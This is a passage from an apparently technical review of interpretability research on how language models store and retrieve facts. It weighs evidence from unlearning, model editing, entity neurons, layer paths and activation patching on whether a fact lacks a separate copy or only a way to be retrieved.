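The attribution patching result matches what the shared-representation account predicts for a change to the readout. The model no longer completed the sentence correctly but still picked the right option in multiple choice about three-quarters of the time. When Guo and colleagues confined the training to the lookup MLPs, forgetting carried over to multiple choice. Scores on MMLU, which is also a multiple-choice test, differed little between the rows, so the model had not lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general.

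However, forgetting also carried over when they trained every parameter. The scores of 11.0 and 19.6 per cent are both below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, so the gap between them does not show that lookup training removed more knowledge. The experiment also lacks a same-answer control. Every forgotten athlete played basketball and none of the retained ones did, so a model could succeed by avoiding the word "basketball".

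In a second task, where suppressing one word would not help, Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to give each one a wrong sport. In the multiple-choice test, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the original sport least often, and their accuracy on the inserted sport exceeded that of the other methods by more than 40 per cent. The same method also did best on multiple-choice versions of the CounterFact facts, where the options included both the true answer and the inserted one.

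These results are evidence that completions and multiple-choice items use some of the same neurons. Training changes a neuron's output weights only if the neuron is active on the training text. If multiple-choice items relied on a separate copy of the fact, in neurons that are inactive during completions, training on completions would barely change that copy. But as with Meng and colleagues' edits, the inserted answer may only outweigh an older copy without erasing it.

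Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by switching weights off instead of training them, which makes it harder to write a new answer over the old one. On the selected athletes, switching off lookup weights reduced accuracy on completions to about 33 per cent, the level expected from guessing among three sports. Switching off the weights chosen by causal tracing reduced it to zero, which suggests that the right sport was still affecting the model's answers by steering them away from it. Only the lookup method's effect carried over fully to multiple-choice questions.

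As controls, they tested other athletes, similar subjects in CounterFact and general ability, but not other questions about the edited athletes. A model that misidentified one basketball player as a footballer would pass all of these checks. The edit may therefore have changed how the model identifies the athlete, rather than the single association between the athlete and a sport. The lookup MLPs for the 16 CounterFact facts also contain over 1.1 billion parameters, which leaves room for several copies of each fact.

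### Relearning, probes and smaller differences

Guo and colleagues conclude that training at the lookup stage makes the facts harder to relearn. In their main test of this, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the selected athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to as much as 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20 per cent after lookup edits. That is below chance, so it gives no sign that the facts survived. However, a model that still gave the inserted answers would score low even if it also stored the true ones.

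In this test, editing all parameters, all MLPs or a random selection gave results close to those of the lookup method. The other tasks did not distinguish between the methods. When every athlete in a sport had been given the same new answer, retraining on half of them restored the old answer for the rest under every method, as expected for facts that share an answer. On CounterFact, no more than 7 per cent of the accuracy returned under any method.

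The probes, which Guo and colleagues trained on retained athletes and applied to the edited ones, showed a larger contrast. Probes in early layers still recovered the original sport almost every time after edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, but much less often after lookup edits. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because changing a later layer cannot alter the activations in earlier layers. If a method edits mostly later layers, the sport can still be recovered from the early activations. The probe results therefore confirm that these methods left the lookup intact, but they are not independent evidence that other query forms use it.

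The lookup method also had no clear advantage over training all parameters in some other comparisons. In Gemma-2-9B, probes gave similar results for the two. On most tasks, soft prompts (sequences of vectors optimised to draw out the old answers) recovered little under any method. When the edit gave all athletes in a sport the same new answer, the lookup method did only slightly better than the others on multiple choice. These experiments most strongly support the conclusion that a change confined to late components tends to leave the fact available through another form. They give less reason to think that a developer must find the lookup stage to avoid such a leak.

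### Redirecting one person to another

Ye and colleagues use rank-one concept redirection (ROCR) to make a model treat Stephen King as Donald Trump. ROCR targets the person's identity because the identity stays the same across query forms.

Like the edits of Meng and colleagues, ROCR changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP. Let $k_f$ be the MLP's average activation at the end of King's name over five sentences, and let $h_f$ and $h_t$ be the model's average vectors for King and Trump. The matrix $P$ removes from an activation any component that also occurs in a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The published update simplifies to

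$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(h_t-h_f)\,k_f^{\top}P}{1+k_f^{\top}Pk_f}$$

When the model reads King's name, the new matrix moves his vector towards Trump's. The vector moves a fraction $c/(1+c)$ of the way, where $c = k_f^{\top}Pk_f$. It moves nearly all the way if King's activation is distinctive, but only halfway if $c$ is 1. The formula has no term for 1947 or for the wording of a question.

The table shows how much of the right answer's probability the models lost, with multiple choice corrected for chance as before.

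| Model | Open question | Gap | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 38 / 5 | 29 / 2 |
| Mistral | 59 / 7 | 45 / 6 | 29 / 3 | 22 / −3 |

*Percentage of probability lost, on target facts / on retained facts.*

ROCR is far more selective than the training methods that Ye and colleagues tested, but its effects are still uneven. On Llama, the loss on multiple choice was 0.63 of the loss on gaps, the same ratio as for gradient ascent. On Mistral, the ratio was 0.66, compared with 0.12 for gradient ascent.

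These ratios are a useful baseline because ROCR doesn't train the model on questions or answers. If changing only a person's identity produces a ratio of 0.63 on Llama, the same ratio after gradient ascent can be explained without separate copies for different forms. Mistral's much lower ratio after gradient ascent needs a further explanation, which could be either separate copies or an altered readout. The baseline is not perfectly neutral, because the five sentences that supplied King's activation were in chat format.

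Ye and colleagues also tried replacing Trump's vector with one optimised to produce a refusal. It worked best on open questions, and its effect varied more across question forms than the original method's did. Both methods edit the same kind of weights in response to the same name, so the greater variation must come from how later layers use the inserted vector. The type of replacement can therefore make forgetting depend more on how the question is asked, even if the model stores the fact once.

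The method worked best in early layers, though not the earliest, which fits the view that the model has to assemble the name before looking up facts about the person. The example outputs also show that the method leaves King's identity partly intact. After redirection to Trump, the model wrote that King's family settled in Queens when he was 11, and after redirection to the Apple executive Tim Cook, it wrote about a "Stephen Cook".

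ROCR probably leaves the association between King and 1947 in the weights but prevents his name from leading to it. That would be an access failure, and a question that described King as the author of *Carrie* instead of naming him might avoid it, just as questions that omitted the name avoided RMU's disruption in the *Challenger* experiment.

### Single neurons for people and places

In some models, a single neuron may have a large effect on which person or place the model takes a name to mean. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons and call them entity cells. They gave each of seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. If $z$ is a neuron's activation, standardised against 399 general prompts, its score is

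$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and about equally whichever attribute the prompt mentions. Chen and colleagues instead searched for neurons that matter for one fact under different wordings.

Yona and colleagues applied the search to 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For 99 per cent of them, the highest-scoring neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers. They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a series of factors down to −3. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, a score for recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 subjects, altering the neuron caused a substantial loss of recall specific to that subject without disrupting the model generally.

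They interpret this as showing that the model depends on the neuron, but a factor of −3 makes the neuron write three times its usual output in the opposite direction, which could cancel information about Obama that other neurons supply. Setting the activation to zero would only switch the neuron off, so it would better test whether the model depends on it.

Activating the neurons gave more direct evidence. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X and gave X a vector averaged over all the subjects. They then set one neuron to a value derived from prompts about the right subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, this put the start of a right answer among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.8 per cent with another subject's neuron or with only the average vector. The method is somewhat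 generous, because they chose the activation strength separately for each subject and kept the best result.

Different forms of a name often led to the same neuron. This was true of most misspellings and variants of Barack Obama, the full and abbreviated names of the FBI, and the name of Paris in several languages. This suggests that different spellings and languages can converge early on a common representation of the subject. But the published list of neurons also has the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Those neurons may respond to a shared word rather than to one particular subject.

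The findings vary between models. Instruction training left the highest-scoring neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 subjects in Qwen2.5-7B. Only 40 neurons passed the suppression test in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and activating them restored knowledge for just 5 subjects per model. In OLMo-7B, 37 neurons passed and activating 23 of them restored knowledge, but in the main example for that model, suppressing one subject's neuron also impaired recall about another. Changing a subject's name led to exactly the same neuron in only 30 to 50 per cent of trials across Llama, Mistral, OLMo and OpenLLaMA. These models may spread a subject's identity over several neurons, which a search for single neurons would not capture well.

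Even a perfect entity cell would not show that the model stores each fact about the subject once. Let $e$ be the representation that King's name produces. A model with separate copies could use it as follows:

$$\text{answer}_r(f) = g_r\big(z_{f,r}(e)\big)$$

Here the model can reach the copies of King's year of birth only through $e$. Destroying $e$ therefore makes every form of the query fail, and restoring it makes them all work again, however many copies there are. The same reasoning applies to ROCR, and to Guo and colleagues' edits if they changed the athlete's identity. A shared entry point still rules out routes that are already separate when the model reads the name.

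### More than one path through the layers

Hochman and colleagues examined how the model gets from a subject's name to a particular fact. They define a minimal path as a set of layers that is enough to process the name and still produce the right answer, but is no longer enough if any layer is removed. For example, the model completes their prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

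To find a path, they looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze Merkel's representation without losing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. They then tried skipping earlier layers. Each layer on the path received the output of the previous layer on the path, while skipped layers received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. At each step, the search skipped as many layers as possible while the model still output "German".

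Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the paths had about 6 steps in LLaMA and 8 in Qwen, counting the name's initial embedding. The paths skipped at least one layer for 33.1 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 78.6 per cent in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early. They found a different path for 80.1 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path.

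This redundancy is interchangeable, because both paths answer the same prompt. Elhelo and colleagues found masks specific to a query form, but there is no evidence here that one path serves open questions and another serves multiple choice. The figures also count any path that differs from the original, so an alternative path may share layers with it. Even paths that share no layers might not contain two copies of the fact, because an alternative path could supply enough information about Merkel for the readout to retrieve "German" from its own weights.

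The alternative paths may also play no role in normal recall, even though they are evidence of spare capacity. Hochman and colleagues found them by overriding the activations that the model would normally compute, and they say it is unclear whether the model ever uses the deeper layers this way without intervention. The locations of the paths also depend partly on the method. When the researchers replaced the misleading activations with a frozen version of the subject's own representation, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper.

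Such paths could still matter after unlearning. Guo and colleagues' sports edits changed the MLPs only up to layer 7 or 8, but many of the layers where the alternative paths end come later. If a search of the unlearned model found an alternative path that produced the athlete's original sport, the edit would have missed some of the stored information. Finding no such path would be weaker evidence that the fact was deleted, because Hochman and colleagues' search takes the largest possible jump at each step and can miss paths.

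### Where a fact can be changed

A successful edit does not by itself show where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether the two are related, using 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, the study used causal tracing to estimate how much information each layer carried about it. It then edited the fact at different layers with the method of Meng and colleagues, and measured how far the probability of the new, false answer rose towards 1. If editing works best where the fact is stored, edits should be more successful at layers with stronger tracing effects.

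The tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

However, the edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explains so much of the variation largely because the last layer did worse, and there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. The study also included ordinary fine-tuning and several other goals, such as erasing the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Success varied more in these experiments, yet the tracing results still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. The mismatch therefore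 seems real and not just a result of edits that nearly always worked.

The study suggests that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override what others contribute. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. If a subject's representation has to pass through several transformations before the model can answer, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, even one that stores nothing about the fact. For example, if an edit to an early step made the model represent King as another person, the model would give a different year of birth. They did not perform any edits, so this remains a hypothesis.

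It also limits what Guo and colleagues' results can establish. Their edits to the lookup layers may carry over to multiple choice because those layers store the athlete's sport, or because both forms of question pass through them to reach a fact stored elsewhere. Causal tracing did poorly in their experiments, which fits the earlier finding that it is a bad guide to where to edit. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested its edits only by having the model complete statements, including reworded ones. An edit that succeeds on that test at almost any layer could still leak when the question takes another form. Guo and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of layer matters more for preventing this leak than for changing the trained answer.

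## Telling a missing fact from a missing way to retrieve it

Ablating or editing a finished model does not easily distinguish a missing copy of a fact from a missing way to retrieve it. Researchers have instead tried following facts through training to see when each query form starts to work, and controlling what a model has learned about a query form before training it on the fact.

### Facts that arrive late in some forms

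Elhelo and colleagues took the first approach with OLMo 3. Their test, introduced earlier, checks whether a fact the model can retrieve through one form is also available through every other form the model can already handle, as it would be if every form drew on one shared store.

They followed 230 facts in six forms over 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, most of them about 14,000 training steps apart. They counted a fact as retrieved when the probability of the answer's first token, corrected for chance and averaged over ten wordings, passed 0.6. They counted a form as working once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts through it. The prediction failed for 50.3 per cent of combinations of fact and form in the 32-billion-parameter model, close to the 47.9 per cent already reported for the smaller one. Raising the retrieval threshold to 0.8 lowered the larger model's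 failure rate to 33.5 per cent, on fewer combinations, but left the smaller model's almost unchanged.

The exclusions favoured the shared-store explanation. In 175 further combinations the fact was late, but by the expected checkpoint the model had lost either the fact under the other forms or its ability to handle the tested form. Counting these as failures would raise the smaller model's failure rate to about 55 per cent.

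| Query form | Form starts to work | Combinations tested | Facts on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to complete | 70,000 steps | 135 | 31.9% |
| Gap | 70,000 steps | 175 | 47.4% |
| Open question | 85,000 steps | 163 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps | 148 | 72.3% |
| Picking the wrong answer from two | 868,000 steps | 191 | 41.9% |
| True or false | End of long-context training | 219 | 65.3% |

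However, the test requires that when a fact first appears under one form, it also appears at the same checkpoint under every other form that already works. A delay of one checkpoint counts as much as a delay that lasts for the rest of training. A single stored fact that grows stronger during training would produce such delays, because some forms need a stronger fact than others. In the earlier calculation, where $w$ was the fact's strength, a four-option question passes the threshold at $w = 7$ and an open question with 360 rival answers at $w = 540$.

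If a form starts to work only after the fact has appeared elsewhere, the fact is on time only if the model can retrieve it through that form at the first checkpoint where the form counts as working. A form counts as working once the model can retrieve a quarter of the facts through it, which guarantees at least 58 of the 230 facts at that checkpoint. On the form that asks for the wrong answer, about 80 facts were on time, not many more than that minimum. True-or-false judgements did better, but they started to work at a checkpoint that followed a whole stage of training, so many facts could cross the threshold together. The rates in the table therefore depend partly on how quickly each form came into use and how far apart the checkpoints were.

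A fairer test would require a form to work for most of the facts before counting any as late, and would report how long the delays lasted. A single store could explain delays of one or two checkpoints, but many long delays under forms that already worked well would be hard to explain that way.

### Interactions between fact and form

The statistical version of the test has a similar weakness. Elhelo and colleagues divided the variance in the log-probability of the right answer among four sources. In the final model, the fact explained 35 per cent, the form 3 per cent, the interaction between fact and form 23 per cent, and differences between wordings of the same form 39 per cent. The interaction's share was 4 per cent early in training and 10 per cent at the end of the main stage.

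As the earlier calculation showed, a shared store with nonlinear readouts can violate an additive model of log-probabilities. But with $n$ rival answers and a probability $p$ of the right one, the same calculation also gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log w - \log n$$

The log-odds are the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the form, so a single store would produce an interaction in probabilities but not in log-odds. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would be a simple check, but real readouts may not follow this formula either.

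The order of the facts would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale. If each fact has one strength, and every readout gives stronger facts a higher probability, all forms should rank the facts in the same order. Suppose a model gave the right answer a higher probability for King's year of birth than for the capital of Peru in open questions, but a lower one when filling in a gap. No rescaling of probabilities could remove that reversal. Many such reversals, repeated across wordings, would be evidence against each fact having a single strength, although access failure could still produce them.

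The copies account proposes separate copies for separate operations, which does not explain the 39 per cent due to wording within a form. That share was larger than the share due to the interaction between fact and form. Some wordings may be harder for every fact, and the analysis does not separate these from wordings that suit particular facts.

### Teaching the query form before the fact

Ordinary training teaches facts and query forms together, so when a fact appears late, there are always several possible explanations. Jang and colleagues separated the two by training in stages. They invented 2,000 country-capital pairs, used half in each stage, and ran most of their experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open model.

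In the first stage, one version of the model trained on 1,000 pairs in five forms: a statement, a label such as "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction. The other version trained on the same pairs only as statements, in the same amount of text. In the second stage, both versions trained on identical text, which gave the other 1,000 pairs as statements. Each new fact appeared about eleven times, scattered through Wikipedia text. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts in eight forms and averaged the results over eight training runs. Apart from the training statement, none of the tested forms had appeared in either stage.

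| Query form | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

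*Proportion of new facts for which the model generated the right capital.*

The contrast is sharpest in the last row, the list form. Both versions had learned the new facts from the same sentences and completed those sentences almost perfectly, but only one could answer in list form. The first stage cannot have supplied list-form copies of the new facts, because it did not contain those facts. Its own facts did not have to be true either. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, list-form accuracy on the new facts was still 0.639. When the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, it was 0.900.

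Weak learning does not explain the failure either. The two versions gave the right capital almost the same probability after the training statement, and the statement-only version stayed at 0.000 on the list form even with four times as much second-stage training. If the model had stored a single fact weakly, the extra training would have strengthened it, and the capital would have begun to appear on the list form.

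The separate-copies explanation could still be correct. The five-form version started the second stage with different weights, so training on the same sentences could have changed it differently. Perhaps its earlier training had led it to store each new fact in several places, while the other version stored it in one. Comparing the two versions cannot rule this out, so experiments inside the version that failed provide more direct evidence.

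### Replacing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues next examined the vector at the last position of the prompt, the state $c_r$ in the earlier formula for access failure. They ran the statement-only version on "- Capital of X:" and, at layer 4, replaced this vector with the one the model produces for "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. Putting the list-form vector into the run on the statement lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Using a random vector of the same size did not restore accuracy, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name.

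However, a state transplanted from the same fact may itself contain the answer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU's invented authors and another on all but the authors to be forgotten. The second model predicted 61 per cent of the answer tokens about the missing authors, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. When given the first model's state at the last position, it predicted all of these tokens. The second model had never learned these facts, so the transplanted state must have contained the information. The layer from which this worked varied widely between tokens.

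Jang and colleagues' result holds despite this objection because states from statements about other facts also restored accuracy. At layer 4, a state from a statement about a different country restored it to 0.951, and one from a statement about a currency restored it to 0.946. Neither state could have supplied the missing capital, so the model must have stored the capital and failed to retrieve it from the list form.

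Much of the effect came from a single direction. Jang and colleagues subtracted the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is" to get a vector with no information about capitals. Adding it to the list-form state raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. Removing this direction from the vector that normally restored recall reduced accuracy to 0.010. A direction built from prompts about people worked almost as well on capitals.

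In this small model, the obstacle was largely the colon. Rewriting the prompt as "- Capital of X is" gave 0.948, and replacing the state at the first layer amounts to the same change. Across sixteen prompts, average accuracy was 0.02 when only the last word matched the training statement and 0.97 when the last four words did. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the prompt did not change which forms worked. But the replaced state carried more than the word "is", since by layer 6 a state from "The weather today is" restored almost nothing, while states from statements about other countries still restored about 0.70.

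These experiments support the explanation that the model could not access a fact it had stored, over the explanation that it lacked a separate copy for that way of asking. The statement-only version was trained on the new facts only as statements, and changing one vector, without changing any weights, made that information available through lists. The model had no second copy for lists and did not need one. The experiments do not show that a model stores only one copy when it is trained on a fact in many forms, because the second stage of training never presented a fact in many forms.

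### What the model learns from a sentence

Another experiment by Jang and colleagues complicates the distinction between storing a fact and reaching it. They repeated the second stage with the same sentences, but as the model learned from each one, they usually shifted its state before the answer towards the state that a list, a label or a question produces. They calculated these shifts from other facts and stopped applying them before the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a prompt they had not used to calculate the shifts, rose from 0.024 to 0.943. Random shifts of the same size gave 0.100. Accuracy on the original statement did not fall.

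The weight changes from training on a sentence therefore depend on the model's state as well as the text, and a fact learned in a narrow range of states may be retrievable only from similar ones. If a model learned the same fact from prose and from quizzes while in very different states, each kind of text might leave its own trace, which is one way form-specific parts could arise. However, the shifted training made the fact retrievable through a form that none of the shifts came from, which is consistent with a single trace accessible from many states.

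Another experiment could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could teach a model every new fact in two forms, once with the states kept apart and once with them pushed together, and then make it unlearn one form in each version. If keeping the states apart had produced separate copies, unlearning one form should cause less forgetting of the other in that version.

### Access failure in models that partly succeed

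The complete failures that Jang and colleagues reported cannot explain the late facts in OLMo. Elhelo and colleagues would never have counted a list form with zero accuracy as working in their test, so the 47.9 per cent would include none of its failures.

Partial failures, such as the one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, are more relevant. After statement-only training, this model answered 60.3 per cent of list-form prompts without any intervention, so the form would easily have passed a 25 per cent standard. But the model could not retrieve about 40 per cent of the facts through list-form prompts, even though it could give nearly all of them as statements. Adding the direction that contained no information about capitals raised accuracy to 99.3 per cent. A test that treated the list form as fully working would have counted these failures as evidence against a shared store, when the model only lacked a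 way to retrieve the facts.

Results from Pythia-410M show how such a stage could occur in training. When 5 per cent of the new facts also appeared in the five request forms, accuracy on the list form reached 0.381 for facts written only as statements. At 20 per cent, it reached 0.744. The model gradually learned to use the form, and it could retrieve some facts that way earlier than others, even though training had presented them all in the same way.

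It is less clear that the same thing happened in OLMo. Jang and colleagues found that recall depended mostly on the last few words of the prompt. In Elhelo and colleagues' pretraining tests, every form except statement completion ended with "Answer:", which might help explain why so few facts appeared on time in statement completion. The ending cannot easily explain delays between open questions and fill-in-the-gap prompts, which shared it, unless the earlier instructions changed the model's state in some other way. A half-learned query form also doesn't explain the form-specific components that Elhelo and colleagues found by ablation, since they chose facts that the finished models retrieved reliably under every form.

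OLMo's public checkpoints would allow a direct test. A researcher could choose a fact that the model completes as a statement but misses as an open question, then replace the model's internal state before the answer with the state from an open question it answers correctly at the same checkpoint. The replacement would have to be made before the state encoded the other question's answer. If the model then recovered many such facts, this would indicate that it had stored them but failed to retrieve them. If it did not, the facts might be stored too weakly for the model to answer open questions about them, or they might lack a part that only open questions use.

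The results for Qwen also limit the simple explanation. Replacing the state for a statement with a list-form state reduced Qwen's accuracy only from 0.999 to 0.550, whereas the same change nearly eliminated recall in Pythia-410M. When the useful direction was removed from the restoring vector, Qwen's accuracy was still 0.944, so it had other ways to support the list form. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned invented facts through fine-tuning. Every form required the model to write the answer, so the experiments did not test whether changing the state could restore recognition in a multiple-choice item.

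### Varied examples and later forgetting

Training a model on several wordings of a fact helps it use the fact in new ways. This might be because the model stores more copies of the fact, or because it learns the fact in a form that more kinds of question can retrieve. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with variety by training Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained the model either on one statement in two formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

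Under strict marking, the model had to give the conclusion the question asked for, such as that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on repeated statements of a fact, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often recite a fact they did not use properly. After training on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently help with the harder questions. Twenty-four varied recall and paraphrase prompts, none of them worked applications, reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

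This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that exposure to facts in several forms makes them easier to retrieve through other forms. But applying a fact takes reasoning as well as retrieval, so the gap doesn't measure retrieval alone.

The study's results on forgetting bear more closely on whether variety creates extra copies. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into the 4-billion-parameter model one after another. The model then answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly if every fact had been taught by repeating a statement, and 46 per cent if every fact had been taught with varied examples. If variety protected a fact by storing it in more places, the training used for that fact should matter most to whether the model retained it. To test this, they wrote one fact and then ten others, varying the training for the first fact independently of the training for the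 later ones.

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

*Strict accuracy on the first fact after the ten later ones.*

Varied training on the first fact did not detectably protect it from later training. This counts against the idea that variety creates spare copies that later training leaves alone, although later training could also block several copies at a step they share. O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of the weight changes, and repeating one sentence changed the weights more than varied training did. Some of the benefit of varied training on later facts may therefore come from smaller weight changes.

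In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. The probability of the original statement had still kept a median of 69 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of what it gained when the model learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact written later. O'Neill and colleagues interpret these results as a possible loss of access to facts the model still stores, but they say the evidence is indirect. A sentence can remain probable because the model has kept its general wording, so the probability of the distinctive answer alone would be a better measure. The researchers did not try to recover the facts from the model's internal states.

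### Stored facts that large models do not recall

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same gap in 13 models that had learned their facts in ordinary training. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not consistently recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, models with built-in reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had missed, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded.

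This shows that failures of recall also occur in much larger models and with real facts. But a passage of about 100 words both recreates the conditions of training and narrows the range of plausible answers, much as multiple-choice options do, so a weakly stored fact could pass the test for encoding and still fail the questions. Weak storage would explain the gap between common and rare facts as well as access failure does. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent from unpopular ones, but it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from unpopular ones.

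Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like the source with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Unlike Jang and colleagues' statement-only version, these large models were trained on many kinds of question, as the five-form version was, so a change of wording may rarely block recall in them. However, the tests compared overall distributions of scores, so they could have missed a difference if some facts could be recalled only with one wording and other facts only with the other.

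Some apparent failures of recall are errors in the format or length of the answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. Most of the recall failures were of this kind, and relatively few answers clearly named the wrong thing. A tester should rule out format and length errors before deciding that a fact is missing or inaccessible.

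### The same test on an unlearned model

Jang and colleagues studied forms that the model had never learned to use for the new facts. In unlearning, the model could answer before training stopped it, so applying their test there is an inference from their results. The test is still practical because replacing a state changes no weights and so cannot teach the model anything, but retraining might.

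The closest existing method moves states in the other direction. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take states from an unlearned model and paste them into the original model, at the positions that predict the answer. If the original model still gives the forgotten answer, the pasted states must have left it enough information to do so. For comparison, they do the same with a model that never trained on the facts. Let $\Delta_l$ be the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability at layer $l$. The proportion erased at that layer is

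$$\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never trained}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the never-trained model's state lowers the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's state lowers it by 0.5, a quarter of the information is gone at that layer. The final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those where the never-trained state makes more difference. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had never seen half of the forget set and obtained values between 0.46 and 0.50.

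A low score shows that the answer still forms inside the unlearned model, so the damage is in the later readout. A high score doesn't show whether the fact is gone from the weights. If a question about King no longer puts the model in a state that retrieves 1947, the year will be missing from the model's internal state whether or not the weights still store it. Lee and colleagues found that a single unlearning method can erase to different depths for different types of prompt, which could reflect differences in either storage or access.

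Other researchers have intervened in the unlearned model itself. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) patched activations and restored parameters in unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. According to Lee and colleagues, it concluded that unlearning changed how strongly MLP neurons in the final layers responded, but not what those neurons write. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered forgotten answers in Qwen and Gemma models by shifting their internal states, and takes this as a sign that the answers were suppressed more than removed. It reports the strongest recovery over a range of shift sizes, so its figures describe the worst case.

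Such recoveries are convincing only if the intervention adds no information about the forgotten facts, so Jang and colleagues' use of unrelated facts is valuable. Suppose a model has unlearned King's year of birth through open questions but still gives it when filling in a gap. A tester could ask the open question about King and replace the model's state just before the answer with its state from a prompt about Agatha Christie, born in 1890. The tester would take that state from a layer where 1890 had not yet formed. In one run it would come from an open question about Christie that the model still answers, and in another from a fill-in-the-gap prompt about her.

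If both states restored the answer 1947, the fact would still be stored and the model could still retrieve it for open questions in general. Unlearning would have changed only the state that the question about King produces. If the state from the gap restored the answer but the one from the open question did not, two explanations would remain. The model might have lost a separate copy used for open questions, or it might have kept a shared fact and acquired an exception in the readout for open questions about King.

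The same replacements in a model that never learned King's year of birth should not produce 1947. If they did, the prompts or the states would be supplying the answer. If neither state worked in the unlearned model, the fact might be gone, or the training might have damaged what the model looks up at King's name. A new state at the end of the prompt cannot repair that damage. To check that the unlearned model can still use vectors from the original model, the tester could paste in the original vector for another author at that author's name, then do the same for King. If King's vector produced 1947, the damage would be at or before the lookup, but this would not show that the unlearned model still stored the year.

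## Two-step questions and copies of a fact in different layers

Most of the query forms so far name the subject of the fact. A two-step question describes the subject instead, so the model has to identify it before using the fact. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Mont-Saint-Michel stands?", the model has to identify the country, France, and then retrieve its capital. If it must answer without writing "France" first, it may have to store the capital in more than one place because of the order of its layers.

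### Why one copy may come too early

Each position in a transformer passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. When a prompt names France, the model can look up the capital in the early and middle layers. The two-step question never names France, so the model must first look up where Mont-Saint-Michel is. Suppose it has found the country by layer 15, but the weights that link France to Paris are in layers 5 to 10, which have already run. Attention can carry information about France to a later position, but only into layers above 15. The model therefore needs another link between France and Paris above layer 15.

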